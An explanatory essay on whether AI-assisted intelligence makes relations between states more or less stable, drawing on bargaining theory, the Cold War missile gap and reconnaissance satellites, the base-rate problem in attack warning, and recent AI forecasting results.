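# Does AI-enabled intelligence make relations between states more or less stable?

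## What do stability and AI-enabled intelligence mean?

Governments collect intelligence to learn what other states have, what they are doing and what they intend. They get it from satellite images, intercepted messages, spies and public sources, which produce far more material than people can review. AI-enabled intelligence uses machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples, including the language models behind chatbots) for part of the work of finding, sorting and interpreting this material. Scholars and officials disagree about whether it makes relations between states more or less stable, partly because they disagree about what "stable" means. The question here concerns crises and wars short of a disarming nuclear strike, which is an attack that aims to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

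Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first out of fear that the other is about to attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains the wider term "strategic stability" in much the same way: if both sides wish to avoid war, neither feels pressure to strike first, and any war is deliberate. A government that wants conquest can therefore still start a war in a stable crisis. Better intelligence might increase crisis stability without reducing the number of wars, or the reverse.

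Preemption is attacking because an enemy attack seems imminent. A preventive war is one a state starts because the balance of power looks likely to worsen, even if nobody is about to attack. Misperception is a wrong belief about what another state has, does or intends. The security dilemma, which John Herz described in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed in 1978, arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Intelligence can worsen this dilemma, since states can use the same satellite to watch for an invasion force and to find targets for an invasion of their own.

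### The fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the basic logic of crisis stability. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could still frighten each other into war. The chapter version in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) opens with the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the householder may think the burglar is about to shoot, the burglar may think that the householder thinks so, and each further step in this reasoning adds a reason to fire first.

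Schelling found that the spiral of fear disappeared when he put it into numbers. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking through error or madness, and both sides know these chances. If each chance is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.64 to each side and attacking a rival that means to wait is worth 0.4, so both wait. If either side's chance rises above 0.5, the other does better to attack at once, and since both can see this, both attack. Among rational players who know the basic risks, the fear of each other's fear therefore either leaves the danger unchanged or makes war certain. Robert Powell later argued that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries.

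Schelling found two ways the spiral could return. First, a frightened man is more likely to shoot even when he would rather not, and his fright is visible. The second can happen even when leaders keep their nerve, because warning systems make mistakes. A system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or the reverse, and for a given budget, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. A state that grows more afraid will sensibly demand less evidence before it responds, which raises its chance of attacking on a false alarm. Its rival sees the increased danger and demands less evidence too, so each state's probability of attacking raises the other's. Both states would be safer if they agreed to react more slowly, but such an agreement is hard to check because inspectors cannot observe how long leaders will wait to be sure.

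Two other points Schelling made bear directly on AI. He warned that better warning systems do not always make a crisis more stable, because they can change the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms so that each state, acting in its own interest, accepts more false alarms. The same trade-off applies to machine-learning systems. He also pointed out that a state with no plan to attack should want its rival to see that, because hiding it is dangerous.

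### War as a failed bargain

Fear of attack is only one cause of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked more generally why states fail to settle their disputes without fighting. Both sides lose something in a war, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever the fighting would eventually decide.

Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a territory, and that A would win a war with probability 0.6. War costs each side 0.1 of the stake. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it will accept any settlement that gives it more than that. B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it will accept any settlement that gives A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. In general, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>,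 where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c* terms are the two sides' costs. This holds if the two can divide the stake and neither enjoys gambling for its own sake.

If A judges its own strength correctly but B puts A's chance of winning at only 0.3, B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and will concede at most 0.4. A still wants at least 0.5, so this error rules out a deal, though other errors have different effects.

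| B's estimate of A's chance of winning | Most that B will concede | Settlements both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | none |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.5 to 0.55 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |

The range vanishes only when B underrates A by more than the two sides' combined costs, here 0.2. Smaller errors leave some range, so intelligence that moves B's estimate from 0.3 to 0.45 makes peace possible, while intelligence that moves it from 0.45 to 0.6 only widens the choice of terms. In the last row, B overrates A and will give away more than it needs to, and telling it the truth narrows the range. In this model, more accurate intelligence helps only when it corrects overconfidence.

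States can also misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 0.6, and A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that it would cost B 0.1. A could demand slightly under 0.7, which B would accept either way, or slightly under 0.9, which B would accept only if its costs are high. Since war is worth 0.5 to A, the larger demand gives it an expected 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. That is better than 0.7, so a rational A makes the larger demand and runs a 40 percent risk of war. If A knew B's costs, it would demand just under the most B would accept, and the risk would disappear.

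A cannot rely on B to say what its costs are, because a B with high costs would claim low ones to get better terms. Fearon argues that ignorance alone cannot explain war between rational states, since they could talk. The ignorance persists because states have private information (what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not) and a reason to misrepresent it. The best theoretical case for intelligence as a cause of peace is that it lets a state find out for itself instead of taking its rival's word.

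The case that intelligence makes relations more stable is weaker when only one side has good intelligence. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan's intelligence service was far superior and had given its commanders a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. Sharing that picture might have persuaded the Russians to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances, so Japan's intelligence did not correct Russia's error.

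Fearon knew of no clear instance, in any international crisis, of leaders lowering their estimate of their own chances of winning because the other side had stood firm, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. If that is right, intelligence about willingness to fight may affect a crisis more than intelligence about forces, but willingness is much harder to photograph. Fearon also lists causes of wrong estimates other than hidden facts, including nationalist emotion and the complexity of predicting a war. Better analysis might help with the complexity, but better sensors probably could not correct for the emotion.

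Some wars would happen even if both sides knew everything. Let A's true chance of winning be 0.3 today, and suppose both sides know it will rise to 0.6 and stay there. Each side again loses 0.1 by fighting, and the period before the shift accounts for a tenth of the value at stake. If B fights now, it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If it waits, A will later be able to demand 0.7 and leave B with 0.3. Even if A gives B everything until then, B gets only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, so B attacks. A would promise to take only 0.3 forever, which would leave both sides better off than war, but once A is stronger it will gain by breaking the promise, and nobody can enforce it.

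This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once it has the advantage. Fearon uses it to explain preventive war, in which the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. He sees something similar in Germany's alarm at Russian growth before 1914, though he thinks the alarm made Germany more willing to take risks and did not cause the war by itself. A commitment problem also arises when attacking first brings a large enough advantage. Powell (2006) argued that commitment problems may help overcome the limitations of explanations based on information alone. When the problem is commitment, more accurate intelligence would correct no error and might show B its decline sooner.

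### What AI does in intelligence

As of 2026, AI is used in intelligence work to find objects in images, combine data from many sensors, translate and summarize text, and forecast events. The best-documented system is Maven Smart System, the software platform that came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative founded in 2017. The data company Palantir is its main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system based on public demonstrations and unpublished company documents.

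Computer-vision models scan live satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, for a person to check. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Maven then combines the detections on one map with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. The version US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

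Language models, which came later, let an analyst question documents and detections in ordinary English. A former technology chief of the program said they absorb thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help people interpret what an adversary intends. General-purpose models also translate. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report that within the previous year AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. Another American program, ASPEN, aims to provide warning. It builds a baseline of an adversary's normal activity, searches for unfamiliar behavior and tries to anticipate events, according to *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from NGA, the US agency that analyzes satellite imagery.

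AI has made targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before. NATO has its own version, which reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 (Janes 2026). CSIS maintains that the speed does not reduce the quality of judgment, but its figures measure output and staffing, not errors. The figures are also about targeting, and a system can be very good at finding launchers without showing whether their owner intends to use them.

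Maven also shows how hard it is to separate surveillance from attack. On the same screen where an analyst confirms a detection, an operator can compare available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then order the attack. A rival that learns of such a system cannot easily tell whether its owner wants it to warn of attacks or to find targets, which is another example of the security dilemma.

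### Three positions

Optimists expect AI-enabled intelligence to be stabilizing. If leaders learn sooner and more accurately what a rival has and is doing, surprise attack becomes harder, groundless fears fade, and fewer governments go to war expecting an easy win. The introduction to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, presents the argument that AI may help decision-makers pick out signals from noise in a crisis and that surveillance from space gives them more time to understand what is happening. Horowitz adds that faster recognition of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think before they respond. Neither work adopts this position. NGA comes closer to advocating it by promising its customers advance warning, but it is describing its own product.

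The roundtable's introduction describes its contributors as "collectively pessimistic in the short to medium term." They expect emerging technologies, including AI, to create incentives for preemption, make misperception and accidents more likely, and leave leaders so little time to decide that they rely on mental shortcuts. Pruet and colleagues share some of this worry. They write that weak awareness of a rival can invite preemption, but that better awareness can encourage adventurism, because a government that feels sure of victory is more willing to fight. They also fear that faster decisions could cause spirals of escalation. Their paper draws on interviews with former officials, generals and laboratory directors, who acknowledged that none of them could predict the outcome.

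Skeptics doubt that the effect will be large in either direction. Horowitz associates Jon Lindsay and Joshua Rovner with the argument that people expect more of a new technology than institutions can do with it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well organizations absorb it. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), which is not about AI, makes a more fundamental argument. It accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary for war but not as sufficient, and concludes that the outbreak of any particular war is partly a matter of chance. On that view, a state could know much more about its rivals and still be unable to say which of its crises will end in fighting. Horowitz, who writes about nuclear forces, takes none of the three sides. He finds logical arguments for both danger and safety, but as of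 spring 2026 no empirical evidence that could decide between them.

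## Did reconnaissance satellites make the Cold War more stable?

There is little direct evidence about AI, so this section examines the closest precedent, the reconnaissance satellite. In 1960 the United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit. Within about a year it learned that the Soviet lead in long-range missiles, which Americans had feared since 1957, did not exist. Optimists can cite this as a case of better intelligence calming a dangerous rivalry, but the Soviet reaction and the number of missiles the United States went on to build make that less clear.

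### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In a National Intelligence Estimate a month later, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if they rushed. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961.

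Nobody had hard evidence for the figure of 500. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces it to an earlier scare over bombers, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of declassified documents and essays. Analysts had forecast 500 Soviet long-range bombers, assuming that the factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists then noticed from the tail numbers that the batches were of five. This discredited the bomber forecast, and Air Force intelligence reused the number for missiles.

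American planners mainly feared a surprise attack. By 1959 they thought about 100 missiles could destroy nearly all American bomber bases. *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* had already warned that the most critical years of the missile gap would be 1960 to 1964. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear. In February 1959, while pressing the West with a six-month deadline over Germany, he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts believed him. The weakness of his missile force was private information of the kind Fearon described, and he had good reason to misrepresent it.

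Some evidence suggested that the Soviet missile force was small. By August 1958 the Soviets had fired only six ICBMs in tests, which seemed too few for a force of hundreds, but analysts could not rule out a larger program that they had failed to detect. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the test ranges but never covered most of the places where missiles might be. President Eisenhower halted the flights for sixteen months because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was due to photograph a suspected missile base at Plesetsk. To prove that no large force existed, the Americans needed to photograph almost everywhere missiles might be, and they no longer had a plane that could do this safely.

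The agencies' next estimate, in August 1960, had 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force expected the Soviets to have 700 ICBMs in mid-1963, the CIA expected 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200. The Air Force wanted a large missile force of its own, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for money.

Eisenhower had approved Corona, a CIA satellite, as a way around the problem on 7 February 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The satellite would send its exposed film back to Earth in a canister. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) describes how an aircraft had to catch the canister in midair as it came down by parachute. The first twelve missions failed. The first film, which arrived on 19 August 1960, held more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had produced.

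It took thirteen months and several kinds of evidence to bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 missiles, although Muszyński-Sulima writes that this one flight did so within a month. Bird and Bird's documents show that the first film contained no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs, and that a December flight was the first to photograph an ICBM site. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax, but his word alone was not enough to settle the question. Test data showed that the Soviets were developing two newer missiles, which made them less likely to deploy many of the first type, a cumbersome rocket that could not be kept fuelled for long. Film from June and July then revealed two launch complexes. On 21 September US intelligence agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers (Office of the Historian,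 *National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961).

The table compares the agencies' estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers that later analysis established.

| Date | Estimate of February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Air Force dissent, September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 50–100 | 10–25 (for September) | about 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 100–200 | no figure | about 100 | 38 |
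| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 150–300 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The September figure was still several times too high for 1961, but the forecast for 1963 was right. The photographs also reduced the disagreement between the agencies, though the Air Force still expected more than twice as many missiles as the others did. Other findings were less reassuring, as the new evidence strongly supported the agencies' earlier belief that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO countries in Europe.

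### How the satellites could have helped

The United States overrated the Soviet Union when it believed in a missile gap, but in Fearon's bargaining model that kind of error does not cause war. Correcting the error mattered more because it eased the fear of surprise attack. A president who believed that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground had reason to act on the first doubtful warning, and Soviet leaders who understood this had reason to act quickly too. In September 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Soviet ICBMs gravely threatened a number of American cities but posed only a limited threat to nuclear forces based in the United States. A president who accepted that judgment had time to check a warning before acting on it.

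Muszyński-Sulima, drawing on the historian Ernest May, reports that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Corona film of Eastern Europe showed some Warsaw Pact armies raising their readiness, but not by much. This helped President Kennedy conclude that Moscow was not preparing for a major war.

Muszyński-Sulima also argues that Corona ended serious talk in Washington of a preventive strike. General Curtis LeMay, the commander of the bomber force, had urged striking before the Soviets could catch up. The evidence for this argument is weaker. President Truman's reflections on striking first date mostly from the Korean War, a decade before Corona, so the idea may have been fading anyway. The new intelligence could also have encouraged talk of a strike, because the United States learned that the Soviets had only a few missiles, that these were on unprotected sites, and where some of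 them were.

Another possible benefit was a smaller arms race. Bird and Bird write that the 1961 estimate gave the United States its first sound basis in over seven years for deciding which weapons to buy. The Air Force at first wanted several thousand Minuteman ICBMs and later asked for 2,000. Roswell Gilpatric, then deputy secretary of defense, recalled in an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended 1,000.

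Even so, 1,000 missiles was a very large force to build against a rival with a few dozen. Gilpatric told the broadcaster WGBH that officials had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap favored the United States, yet the build-up continued. At the time of the Cuban crisis, the country had about 170 ICBMs and 600 B-52 bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*. By 1964 it had more than 800 ICBMs, while the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 missiles that could reach it. Muszyński-Sulima points out that defense spending fell as a share of the economy, but that can happen while spending rises. Gilpatric attributed the Air Force's demands to rivalry with the Navy, whose submarines also carried missiles, and photographs of Soviet launch sites had little bearing on that rivalry.

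Both sides also came to tolerate reconnaissance satellites, though they had never tolerated reconnaissance aircraft. In 1955 Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which would have let each country fly over the other's territory. Then the Soviet satellite Sputnik passed over the United States without permission, which made it hard for Moscow to object when American satellites passed over the Soviet Union. The Soviets built reconnaissance satellites too, and in later treaties the two sides promised not to interfere with each other's. This made watching a rival much less dangerous than it had been with the U-2, whose flights had provoked a crisis.

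### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric told businessmen in Virginia that the administration now believed the United States could respond to a Soviet surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could use by attacking first. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts from the speech, in which he also spoke of American "nuclear superiority" and announced faster deliveries of missile submarines and a larger production capacity for Minuteman missiles. Realtime 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed* quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Kremlin boasts.

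Kennedy read the speech beforehand. Gilpatric later said it was meant to convince Moscow that the United States was ready to meet any threat over Berlin, and to persuade NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Soviet leaders learned from the speech that Washington knew how few missiles they had, and that their threats over Berlin would carry less weight.

Khrushchev could not quickly make the boast true. In April 1962 he noted that matching American long-range missile forces would take a decade. The Soviet Union did have plenty of shorter-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), an internal CIA study, concluded that the main attraction by far of putting missiles there was to change the balance of power. As few as 40 launchers in Cuba would increase the Soviet missile threat to the United States by more than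 60 percent, much sooner than the ICBM program could. On this reading, better American intelligence and the decision to publicize it helped bring about the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

Historians now put less weight on this explanation. Gaddis (2008), in *The Cold War*, writes that they assumed for many years that the exposure of Soviet weakness drove Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, but that it was not his main reason. The CIA analysts, who had no access to Soviet archives, also listed a stronger hand over Berlin, the challenge from China and the protection of Cuba itself. They warned that two or more opinions were possible on almost every question of Soviet motive. The exposure was probably one reason among several, and the speech contributed more to it than the satellites did, because Washington could have known the truth and kept quiet. Its allies, however, would then have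 kept worrying about a gap that did not exist.

Ignorance also did harm. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the scholarship, finds that belief in the missile gap raised tensions while it lasted and helped lead the United States to place missiles in Europe.

In the CIA study's judgment, Khrushchev also did not expect to hide the largest missile sites in Cuba from American aircraft. He went ahead because he wrongly thought the United States would accept the missiles whenever it found them, so the prospect of discovery did not deter him.

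### Do states with satellites fight less?

One rivalry cannot show whether satellites generally make war less likely. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) studied militarized disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. In these disputes, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did.

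Early and Gartzke explained their reasoning in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Unlike most spying, satellites keep working after the target knows about them. A government planning an invasion therefore knows that its victim will see the troops gather, and a government with satellites has less reason to preempt, because it can see that nobody is about to attack. Satellites also help an attacker find targets, but because both sides know about that advantage, Early and Gartzke expect it to win the stronger side a better deal without a war. Peace would then depend partly on concessions by the weaker side, which might not consider itself better off.

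The two political scientists report that the result holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Their abstract and popular summaries give the direction of the effect but not its size. "Significantly less likely" means that chance alone would rarely produce the pattern, so the effect could still be small.

The main difficulty is that states with satellites also differ from other states in other ways. They are richer and stronger, and the first to have satellites also had nuclear weapons. For most of the Cold War, any two states that both had reconnaissance satellites were also both nuclear powers, which gave them another strong reason to avoid a bloody war. The Lowy article does not name nuclear weapons among the controls. Adding them would only partly solve the problem, because a statistical model cannot separate the effects of two things that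 nearly always occur together. The problem is worst for the strongest result, which is for pairs of states that both had satellites.

States with dangerous enemies have more reason to buy satellites and more occasions to fight, a bias that would tend to hide any pacifying effect. The study also controls for power and rivalry, which answers the simplest objections. It is decent evidence that satellites do not generally make serious conflict more common, but weaker evidence that they prevent it. Its result is an average, so there can be large exceptions, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

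Early and Gartzke applied their theory to Ukraine in January 2022, in an article for the political science site Good Authority. Satellites had made the Russian build-up impossible to hide. Without surprise, Moscow would need a large, expensive and risky invasion to succeed, and they thought this could make President Putin hesitate. Russia invaded the next month, which shows that an attacker may go ahead even after losing the advantage of surprise. One war does not refute a statistical tendency, however, and the article had warned that satellites are good at showing what a state is doing but not why.

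### What carries over to AI

In 1960 the United States had too few photographs to locate Soviet ICBMs. The CIA had no more than a dozen full-time analysts working on the problem, but according to the agency history in Bird and Bird, doubling or tripling their number would probably have made little difference for a year or two. Photographs from the Corona satellites later corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap. Governments are now short of analysts instead, so AI could correct a similar mistake today, but only if the evidence is already in the images.

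AI should be particularly useful for showing that weapons are absent. US intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force for years, partly because they could not search enough of the country to rule out more missiles. By September 1961 they had good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Software can search a whole country repeatedly at little cost. However, early ICBMs needed large fixed sites near railways, while a rival today can hide or move much of its arsenal.

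The missile gap is not evidence that faster intelligence is stabilizing. In 1961, the United States needed to estimate how many missiles the Soviets would have over the next few years, so a two-month delay between taking a photograph and revising the estimate did little harm. The slow film was also a poor guide for attacking anything that could move, whereas the live feeds in Maven are useful for both warning and attack.

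Many more countries also have satellites now than during the Cold War. Wilson (2021) cites a 2018 US Air Force count of 38 countries with reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites and 666 such satellites in orbit. If satellites calm relations most when both sides have them, as Early and Gartzke found, their spread should help. But access to images is spreading faster than the ability to interpret them. If two rivals buy the same images, the one with better software will learn more from them.

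The weaker side can't easily see that difference. Anyone with a good telescope can track a satellite's orbit, but the quality of the software that reads its images is secret. Early and Gartzke's explanation depends on the attacker knowing that it is being watched, and on both sides knowing roughly what advantage the watching gives. By contrast, they argue, a secret learned by a spy tempts a state to use it in an attack, because revealing it would let the enemy fix the weakness. An advantage in AI analysis may be more like the spy's secret than the satellite.

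## Can machine analysis prevent surprise attacks?

The missile gap was a mistake about how many weapons a rival had. To prevent a surprise attack, a government also has to learn when the rival intends to use them, early enough to respond and with enough confidence to act. AI helps greatly with collecting and comparing the evidence. It does less to increase confidence, partly because attacks are so rare that even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms.

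### How indications and warning works

Indications and warning is the intelligence task of watching for signs that a rival is preparing an attack. Analysts work out what the rival would have to do before attacking, such as calling up reservists, moving ammunition forward or setting up field hospitals near the border. They then watch for these steps and compare what they see with normal activity, since armies also move troops and ammunition for exercises.

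For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) interviewed British and American officials, academics and companies about what machines could add. Human analysts can follow only a few places closely, and they sometimes miss evidence because they do not know a source exists. Software can monitor troop movements around the clock and cover countries that intelligence agencies usually neglect. It can also compare activity with a normal baseline, as the American program ASPEN does, and combine many sources, as Maven does. A weak sign in one source can then prompt a search in the others.

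How far ahead a model can predict depends on the question. Scores that forecast a country's political instability cover years, while predictions of where troops or violence will appear next cover days or weeks. As of April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues knew of no system that could consistently predict geopolitical crises with high accuracy. They compared the task to forecasting a forest fire, where a model can map the dry wood and predict how a fire would spread, but not when somebody will strike a match. In a surprise attack, the equivalent of striking the match is a leader's decision to attack, which the leader has strong reason to hide.

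### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a rival prepares an attack in 1 week out of every 1,000. A warning system detects 95 percent of these preparations and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the other weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, it will produce an average of 0.95 correct alarms and about 20 false ones (999 × 0.02). The chance that any one alarm is correct is 0.95 / (0.95 + 19.98), or about 4.5 percent. Detecting every preparation would raise this only to 4.8 percent. Most alarms are false because the base rate, which is how often preparations occur regardless of any warning signs, is so low.

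A second, equally good source helps a great deal if its errors are independent, meaning that it is no more likely to be wrong when the first source is wrong.

| When the alarm sounds | Attacks detected | False alarms in 1,000 weeks | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source gives warning | 95% | 20 | 4.5% |
| Two independent sources both give warning | 90% | 0.4 | 69% |
| Either of two independent sources gives warning | 99.75% | 40 | 2.5% |
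| Both give warning, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90% | 10 | 8.3% |

Requiring two independent sources to agree cuts false alarms from about one a year to one in 48 years, but the system then misses nearly a tenth of attacks. This is the trade-off Schelling described. Real sources are also rarely independent. A large military exercise produces both tanks in photographs and orders on the radio, so both sources give a false alarm together and the benefit of the second is mostly lost, as in the last row. The 179 data sources that fed Maven in 2024 therefore provided far fewer than 179 independent checks.

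An alarm is more likely to be correct in a crisis. If other evidence already suggests a 1 in 20 chance that the rival is preparing to attack this week, an alarm from the single source is correct 71 percent of the time. In an ordinary week, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance that the rival is preparing to attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. A good warning system may therefore do more for crisis stability by indicating that no attack is being prepared than by sounding alarms.

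An alarm with only a 4.5 percent chance of being right can still be worth acting on if the response costs little. Moving aircraft to other airfields is worthwhile if it would prevent losses of more than 22 times its cost in a real attack. Calling up the reserves is harder to justify at those odds, and a rival may mistake it for preparation to attack.

Models that forecast political violence show the same problem with real data. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports a model that rated a randomly chosen case of conflict above a randomly chosen peaceful case 93 percent of the time. Its average precision, roughly the share of its alarms that were correct across all possible thresholds, was only 0.27. VIEWS, a leading public forecasting system, predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 small areas on the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. According to *The geometry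 of conflict* (2026), only 7 areas had that many.

### What forecasting systems had achieved by 2026

In May 2026 the consultancy Verisk Maplecroft released a Predictive War Index, which uses machine learning to estimate the probability of war in a country over the next 12 months. The firm says the index would have put Iran's risk at 66 percent in early January, several weeks before the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February (Naik, 2026, *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models*). The model's training data covered 1995 to 2022, so it did not include the war.

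But this was a retrospective test, and the 66 percent was a risk for the whole year that did not indicate war would come in February. Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran the previous June, so many people would have guessed a high risk. The figure means little unless we know how many countries with similar scores stayed at peace. Similarly, an older Verisk model has correctly predicted six of seven government collapses since its launch in October 2023, but Naik does not report how many surviving governments it also predicted would collapse.

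In February 2026 RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, finished a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting, which draws partly on the combined opinions of non-experts. In a test requested by The Economist and reported in *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), the system estimated a 20 percent chance that Iran's regime would collapse or lose power by the end of the year, higher than many experts would have estimated. A single outcome can't show whether that estimate was right, so forecasters judge such systems over many questions, usually with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

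On this measure, language models have improved quickly. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by the forecasting site Metaculus. The organizers expected models to catch up around November 2026, but in July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

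Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from a single round in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself had listed the same weakness. Another criticism is that entrants could see the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August none of the 527 entrants had reliably beaten that price. Neither had the superforecasters, so this is a poor argument for human superiority. In Metaculus's live contests, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons, but the last covered the second quarter of 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

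Matching the best human forecasters on average still falls well short of warning of surprise attacks. ForecastBench includes questions on share prices and economic statistics, for which there is plenty of past data. Somebody also has to think of asking about a particular attack. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025) opened on 18 June 2025, six days after Israel began bombing the country. The final forecast from its human crowd was 92 percent, and the United States struck within days. By then, though, Washington was openly considering a strike, and the crowd may have made its last forecast after the strike happened.

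AI appears less capable in tests on armed conflict alone, though some of these tests used old models. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both released in 2024, whether deaths in a country would rise at least 30 percent above their recent level over the next 30 days. The test set had 660 cases from 22 countries. For the four countries that get the most news coverage per violent event, including Israel and Iran, GPT-4o answered no all 120 times and missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that used only figures on recent violence, without even the country's name, predicted all five but also raised 17 false alarms.

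The comparison was not quite fair, because at first the language models got only the country's name and the dates. When Nemkova added three months of event counts, GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations, but both models did worse overall. The models seem to have relied on a country's reputation for violence, which is a bad guide to when violence will suddenly increase.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested newer models on the Iran war as it unfolded. At each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, the models received only the news available at the time, so they could not have learned the answers in training. Some models predicted escalation before the fighting began. On 42 questions with checkable answers, the models were more reliable about economics and logistics than about political signals among several governments. The study covered only one war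 and was not intended as a forecasting contest.

People who use conflict models in their work report a similar limit. Corrado Scognamillo of the United Nations Development Programme told The Economist that his team finds three public models, including VIEWS, useful only where violence is already under way. He considers all models unreliable for predicting the start of a new conflict. The best predictor of conflict is past conflict, which is little help in predicting an attack by someone who has been quiet until now.

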